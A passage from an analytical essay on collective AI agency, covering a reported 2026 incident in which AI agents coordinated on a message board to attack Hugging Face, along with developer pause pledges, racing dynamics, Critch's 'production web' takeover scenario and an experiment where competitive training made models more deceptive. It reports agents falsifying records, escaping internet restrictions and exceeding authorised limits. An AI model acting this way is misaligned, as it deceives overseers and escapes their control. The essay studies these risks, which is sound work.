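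A better experiment would give agents solvable tasks, let them join a board with established rules, and test whether an agent obeyed a HOLD even if that meant failing its task. A second set of agents would receive the same facts without any orders or named owners. If only the first set gave up their tasks, the cause would be the order itself rather than the facts.

A project that outlived its founders would also support Grinbaum's view. The handover from PHASEONE10841 to its successor is a modest example. A harder test came early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Nobody outside OpenAI has explained why. Activity fell sharply, but another agent was coordinating work by the 13th, and a later wave of agents found the board and adopted the earlier agents' rules for signing messages.

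The signed messages show that a convention lasted longer than the agents that invented it. They are weaker evidence that a goal did too, because new agents with similar training and the same kind of task could have started with the same goal.

In early July, OpenAI erased an earlier board when it rebuilt the system that the agents had been using. Within days, agents had created new boards. Shared habits from training are a more likely explanation than a collective that survived, because the old messages could not have guided the new agents. The agents also did not have to overcome a serious attempt to stop them, since OpenAI's leaders had not yet understood what the board was for.

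### The limits of the record

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They left much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues worry that the analysts also exaggerated how well the agents in the attack coordinated, which would make Grinbaum's interpretation look stronger than it is.

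About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although the investigators found only small tests of falsification. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance, and could remove confidential details from the report.

Even a complete transcript might not show why an agent acted as it did. Grinbaum treats the written reasoning as a record of the reasons agents expressed, which may differ from the real causes of their behaviour. An agent that wrote "We should obey collective" might have been deferring to the group, or justifying a choice it would have made anyway. To find out, researchers could remove another agent's message and see whether the choice changed. The formal test of collective agency also depends on such experiments, but OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use, so Wijk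 and colleagues could not run the test.

### Emergent agency

In 2025 Lewis Hammond and colleagues had already listed this kind of risk, which they called "emergent agency", among the risks from systems of many advanced AI agents. They were concerned that a group may develop abilities or goals that its members lack. About two weeks before reports of the incident appeared, Reid and colleagues similarly warned of agent populations with collective abilities that no single agent has and nobody has approved.

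The July events support the warning about abilities more than the one about goals. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have achieved alone, though they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted. But the aim of passing the test came from the tasks OpenAI had set.

The conventions were less surprising. Grinbaum cites a 2025 experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which language models settled on shared conventions through local interactions, without anyone imposing them. He also cites work in which agents developed norms about enforcing norms, and in which an agent's judgement shifted when it faced a majority or agents that seemed more competent. Such conformity may explain why some hesitant agents joined the attack, even if they did not fully share its aim.

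Since August, researchers have begun recreating parts of the incident. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), half the agents had tasks they could not finish, and one line in the configuration listed a shared message board. That line was enough for agents to start coordinating there. The experiment reproduced the first step of the incident, in which stuck agents ask for help, but not the organisation that followed.

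*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, including answers to tasks. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) compares the agents on the wiki and the July board to people in a disaster, who often make sacrifices to help strangers, and argues that the agents had built social networks with their own norms and governance. A second case makes it less likely that the July board was a freak accident, but it doesn't show which of the two readings is right, since agents from the same developer may share the same habits.

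More evidence may follow. OpenAI is analysing about 50 petabytes of data on its agents' activity and expects the work to take months, according to SGGP's Vietnamese news report *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*.

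## AI developers' calls for a slower pace, and what their companies did

Two months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI developers, including his own company, had to slow down. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that the agents in the attack had behaved in a way that could have been catastrophic had they been more capable. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), and models were still growing more powerful.

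An industry can speed ahead while its own leaders ask it to slow down, even if it has no goal that its members lack. Such a goal could also explain the behavior, but less simply.

### A race that neither company wants

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, can each race or slow down. The table shows how each company's leaders would rate the four possible outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B slows down | B races |
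|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would have got by slowing down together. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

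Petrol stations play a similar game when they set prices. Some seem to avoid undercutting one another and keep prices high, because each can see and match a rival's cut within minutes. AI developers can't easily see one another's training runs, and a company that got far enough ahead might have little to fear from its rivals' response.

Scott Alexander popularised the general form of the problem, the *multipolar trap*, in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, minus $1 for every farm that releases waste into the lake. A filter costs $300 a month, so if all the farms use filters, each earns $700. An owner who switches his filter off earns $999, which gives the others a reason to copy him. If they all do, nobody earns anything.

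Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He wrote that imagining the system that pollutes the lake as an agent makes it easier to see how far it is from being one. If the price of a filter fell to 50 cents, every owner would install one for his own benefit, and the pollution would stop. An agent that wanted dirty water would then look for another way to pollute the lake, but the lake has no such agent.

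Unlike one polluter among a thousand on the lake, a single company in the AI race can matter a great deal, because the most advanced AI is whatever the fastest developer has built.

The result also depends on the payoffs. If leaders believe that unsafe AI would harm the winner too, racing ahead alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. Company A then gets 2 from racing whatever B does. Slowing down gets it 3 if B also slows down and 1 if B races, so A should slow down if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Reassurance might be enough to end such a race. But if leaders prefer both companies racing to both slowing down, they are not in a trap. Two racing companies look much the same in all three cases, so the evidence for which case applies has to come from what they do when a rival slows down or a binding rule becomes possible.

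### From the 2023 board crisis to the 2026 letter

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its non-profit board kept control of the business so that it could put humanity's benefit ahead of investors' returns. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to join him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back under a mostly new board.

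The evidence that this was a fight over speed is weak, though people often remember it that way. Lawyers who reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days in Altman's absence and had publicly favoured a much slower pace two months earlier, also denied that the board had acted over a specific disagreement about safety. The employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

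Anthropic's case fits the payoff table more closely. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped this promise in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Semafor, a news site, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that feared the outcome worth 1 in the table would reason the same way.

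Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro called in June for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or pause together, Quartz (2026) reported. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate pace. The letter had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list saved that day by a user called akrolsmir (2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. By the next day, the letter had 1,224 signers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it as companies, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

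The signers included company leaders as well as staff, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Another signer, the AI researcher John Schulman, hoped the letter would create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such knowledge would help most in the version of the game where each company would slow down if it expected the others to.

Amodei's September essay went further than the letter and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, because outsiders cannot check a promise to slow down without access to the company. At the end of September, the largest developers signed a voluntary accord at the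 White House.

On 30 November Amodei called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one, and he wanted regulators to have the power to block training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

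### What the companies stopped

The companies' essays are harder to dismiss because, in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back work they had planned. In the table, *pretraining* is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

| 2026 | Company | What it held back | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
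| August | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, for several weeks, and outside tests of hacking skill | Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | An agent in training had got around internet restrictions |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests |
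| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

By August the leading companies seemed to be "sort of paused", as Siegler (2026) put it in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. He compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He acknowledged that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

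Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's September pause did real harm to the company's competitive position. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

Four of the five pauses followed an incident or a failed test, when even a company that cared only about money might have stopped to avoid lawsuits or a worse accident. The November delay was the exception, so it is the best evidence that a company can slow down by choice. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. It barred each new model from research on the next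 one's capabilities for 14 days.

Anthropic continued smaller research projects, however, which would make up for some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledged in a note that UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes. He presented the measures as experiments and made no permanent commitment to them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Delaying a release also does not necessarily slow development. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale.

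### Does competition leave them no choice?

The pauses rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which any company that slows down alone must immediately give in to competition. They fit better with a weaker version, in which competition puts companies that slow down at a disadvantage, so they do it briefly, or after an accident has made continuing harmful to them too. If this is right, companies should resume when rivals pull ahead and welcome rules that bind everyone. Anthropic's February policy and its later requests for legislation are both consistent with this. Anthropic has said it will extend the November delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension while competitors kept releasing models would count against even the weaker version.

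ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges the usual argument that competition with China prevents American companies from slowing down, even together. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model back for six more months before release, their Chinese rivals would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink America's lead, but probably not eliminate it. These estimates compare countries, so they offer little reassurance to an American company whose nearest rival is also American.

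If competition is the main cause, shared rules are the natural remedy, and companies need a way to check that others obey them. Pachocki proposed a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower score means a better model. He published some of OpenAI's figures even though competitors would learn from them where the company stood. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, he also wanted developers to commit to limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. But companies test on different data, so their scores may not be comparable. Step-by-step reasoning also makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a company could respect the limit and still advance quickly.

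Outside evaluators could catch some of this, but Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination would need government support. Competition law is an obvious reason, since it is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A treaty would also have to cover countries that do not trust each other.

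The pauses fit a model of separate companies, each weighing its lead against the risk of an accident, better than a model of the industry as a single agent whose goal is speed. This makes the race a weak example of a group goal, even if competition is as strong as the leaders claim.

### Is the race an excuse?

Perhaps the leaders of AI companies would choose to race anyway, and use competition as an excuse. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, described humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". Readers who accept that it is inevitable have little reason to ask whether Anthropic should be building powerful AI. Quartz noted that Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", and said the essay read partly as a positioning statement. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) says the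 company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days before its June call for a slowdown. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay.

A company selling shares has a reason to seem responsible but also a reason not to tell investors that it may hold back its products, so the timing is less damning than it looks. OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Amodei's language varies. In the January essay he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and in the November essay he wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI.

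Mowshowitz, crediting Alexander, suggests a better test, which is to ask Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Someone trapped by competition would say yes, at least if the alternative were racing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because rivals might carry on, but also because of AI's benefits and his belief that it can be built safely. He could consistently prefer a slower race to a fast one and still prefer either to a stop. But his position means that competition is only one of the reasons Anthropic keeps going.

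Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a successful and careful company gets others to copy its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of those practices attracted them, and says that rivals then take more interest in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The strategy works best for the company in front, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay there. Being in front also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei admits, so Anthropic creates some of the pressure on its rivals.

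Leaders who describe the race as a force acting on them leave this out. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, also suspects a commercial motive behind the proposed rules, which he calls "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford to comply and start-ups can't. Rules that help their sponsors may still be good, but his objection is a reason to have someone else write them.

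People can hold leaders responsible without proving that they are insincere. Even if competition really does trap them, leaders can support a binding rule, disclose their progress, or slow down by as much as their lead allows, and people can judge them on whether they do. The law could also require a named executive to approve each large training run and answer for the decision. This would help avoid the problem in the Herald of Free Enterprise case, where no senior individual was guilty enough to convict. However, if competition really does force the choice, dismissing or punishing one executive would mostly bring in another who did the same, so personal accountability works better when every company faces it.

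### Do the members want the same thing?

The third explanation is that the industry has no shared wish to slow down, so there is nothing for a collective goal to override. The July signers asked for tools that would make slowing down possible, a request people can support even if they disagree about using the tools. A policy expert told Fortune (2026) that many signers don't want a pause. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some thought the problems with controlling the newest models could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

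If this explanation is right, companies should behave differently from one another, and a company's pace should change when its leadership changes. There is some evidence that companies do behave differently. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI had shelved a release and Anthropic had put off training its next model. There is little evidence on whether new leadership changes a company's pace, because Shear's time at OpenAI was too short to show what a chief executive who wanted to move more slowly could have changed.

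But disagreement alone does not explain a fast pace. Opinions about speed usually fall on a line from stopping to full speed, so they need not produce circular majorities, in which every option loses to some other option. Suppose that in a company of 100 people, 30 want to stop, 40 want to slow down and 30 want full speed. Slowing down would beat either alternative by 70 votes to 30. If the company goes at full speed anyway, the people in the middle are not deciding its pace. Employees were complaining about who decides when they told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

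The remedy would then be a change in corporate governance. A company could give its safety staff or an independent committee the authority to stop a training run, and protect employees who report that it has ignored a warning. Such authority may not be enough, however. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but when it did so, almost the whole staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. A board that wanted to stop a training run would need its employees' support, or a rule that prevented a competitor from hiring them to restart it.

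## The production web: a scenario of automated companies beyond anyone's control

At OpenAI in 2023, the staff and a large investor could overrule the board. A company without staff would not have this problem, but its board would depend entirely on software. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines an economy of such companies, which he calls the *production web*. His scenario ends in human extinction, although no person or machine planned it.

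### How the story goes

Competing technology firms start selling software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and even settle conflicts with almost no help from them. Companies that keep slower human managers fall behind, which pushes others to automate too.

The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest and trade more and more with one another. They include builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can make almost anything. Together, they need nothing from companies outside the web. One company in the web develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who receive generous payoffs.

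Each company seems to aim at maximising production in its industry. Its real objective is hidden in a large neural network that developers trained on whatever made businesses productive in the early days. People enjoy plenty of cheap goods. But the companies switch from banks to digital currencies for speed, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Courts offer little help, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.

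By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, their facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

In this scenario, production would be a goal produced by selection, because companies that produce faster keep displacing slower ones. Extinction would be an unintended outcome, since nothing in the web steers towards it.

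### Changing who does what

Critch calls the process behind the story a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it leads to the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept and comments as tkgilbert, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome of such a process better than the choices of particular firms do.

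To show that the production web is a process of this kind, Critch retells the story with different agents in the main roles.

| Version | What software takes over first | How companies escape control | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' work | They stop using banks, and regulators lose track | Years |
| Engineering first | Programmers' work | As above | Years |
| Banks adapt | Managers' work | Banks automate too, and countries with strict rules lose business to lax ones | Years |
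| Trading software | Deal-making | They win people over with free houses and favourable news | Months |

All four versions of the scenario end in human extinction. Critch attributes this to a control loop, like the one a thermostat uses to keep a room's temperature steady. Competition keeps replacing slow production methods with faster ones, so whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first hardly affects the outcome.

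The test is weaker than it looks, because Critch wrote all the versions and kept the competition the same in each. A better test would vary competition, the supposed cause, for example by having one company own the whole web or a treaty limit how quickly companies could automate. His theory should then predict a different ending. Critch also assumes in every version that companies nearly always adopt the most efficient method, but large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may object to dealing with machines.

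Critch's other example is a war between two countries that each threaten all-out retaliation against an attack. In one version, a detection system retaliates automatically. In the other, people have orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack. In both versions, the system malfunctions and everyone dies. But Stanislav Petrov's response to the false alarm of 1983 suggests that who is on duty can matter, so being able to imagine the same outcome with different people in the roles does not make it agent-agnostic.

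Critch prefers not to call these processes agents because he thinks the label would confuse more than it helps. For readers who want to use it, he suggests that a process spread across several agents could itself count as an agent if it tends to keep working when somebody interferes with a single member. This resembles the persistence test but is easier to pass. For example, a bus queue would pass because it closes up when someone leaves.

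### Would the owners notice?

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, doubted that competition alone could produce this ending. He argued that competition rewards companies that produce a lot but doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. A company whose AI served its shareholders could automate fully, trade with the rest of the web and grow as fast as its rivals, then spend its wealth on whatever the shareholders wanted. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for its factories, and would have warned the board long before. Since the companies in the story do none of this, Christiano concluded that their AI must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on alignment, raised the same objection.

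Critch replied by describing how a board could lose control of an AI chief executive that mostly does what the board wants. At first the board meets with the AI regularly to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of competition law. The boards face the same prisoner's dilemma as AI developers who would prefer a slower race.

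Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and argues that small shortfalls compound. He points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners valued, almost nothing would be left. This holds only if every loss is permanent and compounds the earlier ones. An AI that understood its owners could notice and correct some of its mistakes.

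Christiano disagreed that Critch's chief executive was nearly aligned. He saw an AI that keeps a board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants as a standard example of misalignment. He argued that an aligned AI would return the company's resources when the board asked for them, however fast it had been working.

This dispute is partly about a word, but it also reflects different expectations about how hard it is to check an AI. If a small team could finish a check in a few days, competition would be the main reason for skipping it, and a law requiring one could solve much of the problem. If a check took nearly as much work as training the AI, better technical methods would matter more.

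The two also disagreed about how much it costs to be decent. Critch expected companies that want only more resources to outcompete those that also care about people. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, then by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, the generous company has grown about 6,900-fold. Its share of the economy has fallen by only about 31%. (Christiano's own rough figure was a half.)

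The result changes if people are expensive to look after. A company that reinvested only 50% would have grown about 105-fold. Its share would have fallen by 99%, but its beneficiaries would still be far richer than at the start. The danger would be that much richer companies could take what they had. Christiano agreed that war and insecure property were the most obvious ways such competition could do harm.

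Another reason Critch expected the ruthless companies to win was that other companies seeking influence might find it easiest to copy or invest in them. He also thought that the automated parts of rival companies might cooperate well on simple aims, such as higher output, while their owners failed to agree on complicated ones, such as protecting human life. Christiano asked for a concrete mechanism. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose ground to them, so competition should not favour that kind of cooperation. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained, which explains why the companies might cooperate but not why their owners would be worse off.

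### Governments as a backstop

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, thought governments would prevent the disaster if their AI advisers were honest. Such advisers would tell leaders that the production web was about to kill them. A handful of countries control most of the world economy and an even larger part of the AI industry, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than survival.

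Critch was less confident. He put the chance at 10% or more that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

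The events of 2026 offer some support for Critch. Leaders of AI companies warned publicly about their own race, and weeks later there were still no new laws. But Shulman had in mind a situation where governments believe their leaders are about to die, and hardly any government believed that. Some companies also paused without a law.

Christiano's position requires AI systems that report bad news unprompted and give up control on request, and owners who still have the power to exercise that control. Even if he is right, shareholders would be better protected than people who own nothing, who would depend on taxes or the owners' goodwill. Critch has to assume that people lose control in steps too small to alarm anyone who could stop it, and that attempts to reach agreement keep failing. He agreed with a reader that a big improvement in either alignment or coordination would make the story implausible.

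Christiano had described a similar future in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In its first half, people train AI systems on goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, because they don't know how to train them on what matters. Companies come to profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and society slowly loses the ability to change course. As in the production web, there is no sudden revolt, but Christiano attributes the failure to the limits of what people can teach an AI, while Critch attributes it to competitive incentives. The second half is less like Critch's story because it depends on AI systems that seek influence for themselves and may seize control when something else goes wrong.

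### When selection works

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made the case for competition in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that evolution by natural selection can happen to anything that meets three conditions:

- *Variation*: the members of a population differ from one another.
- *Inheritance*: later members resemble the earlier ones they descend from or copy.
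- *Differences in success*: some variants spread more than others because of how they differ.

AI systems could meet all three conditions for natural selection. Developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that customers buy. Hendrycks feared that deception and the pursuit of power would often help a system spread.

How fast reckless companies come to dominate the economy depends mostly on the size of their growth advantage. Suppose half the economy consists of careful companies that grow 5% a year and half of reckless ones that grow 10%. After 20 years, the reckless companies make up about 72% of the economy, and after 50 years about 91%. If recklessness adds only half a percentage point of growth, their share after 50 years is just 56%, which gives lawmakers far more time to respond.

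Inheritance matters just as much, because one automated company can copy another's software exactly, whereas a human company's habits may change when its managers retire. Whoever controls what succeeds can direct selection, as dog breeders do. If customers, insurers or regulators could reliably identify deceptive systems and refuse to use them, selection would favour honesty.

### An experiment with persuasive AI

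El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a small version of this process on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote competing versions of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories, and 20 people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose between the versions of each message. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of its audience preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

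The experiment therefore had variation between messages, differences in their success, and inheritance through training. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the results for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training by the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
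| Election disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist election rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

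The trained models were usually more persuasive too. The trained Llama's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version about 56% of the time, and the trained Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version about 58% of the time. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the gain was not limited to simulated customers. These results don't show that false claims caused it.

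Two results suggest that deception does not closely track success. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, although its pitches sold almost no better. Some of the change in deception may therefore come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of which messages win. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages could test this.

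The paper's summary also makes the trade-off look simpler than it was by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods. The largest figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's social media posts. That is still a serious change if a company publishes millions of posts.

Both models were small, and their customers could not return a product, warn their friends or sue. Such responses would make lying less profitable in a real market, at least when people discover the lie. The experiment also has no bearing on whether companies would escape their owners' control.

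Christiano objected that the production web story needs misaligned AI, and El and Zou show one way for competition to produce it. A seller that wants only better pitches could train its model on customers' choices and make the model less honest without intending to. Checking the model after training, as El and Zou did, would reveal the problem, but a company in a hurry might skip the check.

### How close are automated companies?

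In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. It lost money in its first month. It sold metal cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. It also failed to take an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15.

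By the end of 2025, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly made a profit. The researchers had also given the agent an AI boss, but it was less strict than they had hoped and approved far more requests to treat customers generously than it refused. Clear procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, helped more than the boss did. Customers still found ways to trick the agent, and people still handled the physical work.

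Those trials used models that are now old, so they are poor evidence of what AI can't do. In the simulated vending contest of February 2026, a later model organised a price-fixing scheme. But running a shop is much simpler than running a construction firm that builds its own power supply. Critch's story also needs many automated companies that can supply one another with nearly everything.

Economists have begun to study what would happen if AI agents took over more of the buying, selling and management. In Ely and Szentes's model of fast-copying machines, which fits the production web well, the outcome also depends on what buyers can see. If investors could tell which automated companies passed their earnings on to people and which only expanded, they could invest in the ones that passed them on.

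The law could also slow or speed up the process. Arbel and colleagues' algorithmic corporations would make it easier for AI agents to do business, but would keep identifiable human owners. Visible signs should appear before a production web could supply itself. Automated companies would buy a growing share of their materials, energy and repairs from one another, and their boards would cut back on reviews because competitors had already done so.

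## Gradual disempowerment: institutions that no longer need people

Companies in Critch's production web stop serving people once they can get everything they need from one another. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole economies, cultures and states. They expect people to lose influence over these systems slowly, without any AI seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

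1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just by being needed.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
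5. Drift in one system makes the others worse.
6. If all three drift far enough, people permanently lose control of their future, and may even be unable to feed themselves.

Jan Kulveit later put the argument more briefly in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, writing that civilisation serves people mostly because they are so useful to it. His co-author David Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that people could lose control even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals.

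The second step needs a qualification, because being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work or move elsewhere. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the work of enslaved people and treated them appallingly. Retired people do fairly well in many democracies, although few employers need them, because they vote and have savings. The threat from AI is therefore a loss of bargaining power, and work is only one source of that power.

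### Who decides what the economy makes

Kulveit and colleagues note that workers receive about 60% of US economic output and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Companies therefore have to attract workers and please customers, who are mostly the same people.

A simple economy shows what happens as labour's share falls. Suppose workers spend 90% of their wages, and owners of capital spend 40% of their income on consumer goods. Everything else goes on such things as factories, computers and power stations. (The example ignores taxes and foreign trade.)

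| | Today | Labour's share falls | Labour's share falls and output grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 80 | 900 |
| Workers' spending | 54 | 18 | 90 |
| Owners' consumer spending | 16 | 32 | 360 |
| Other spending | 30 | 50 | 550 |
| Workers' part of all spending | 54% | 18% | 9% |

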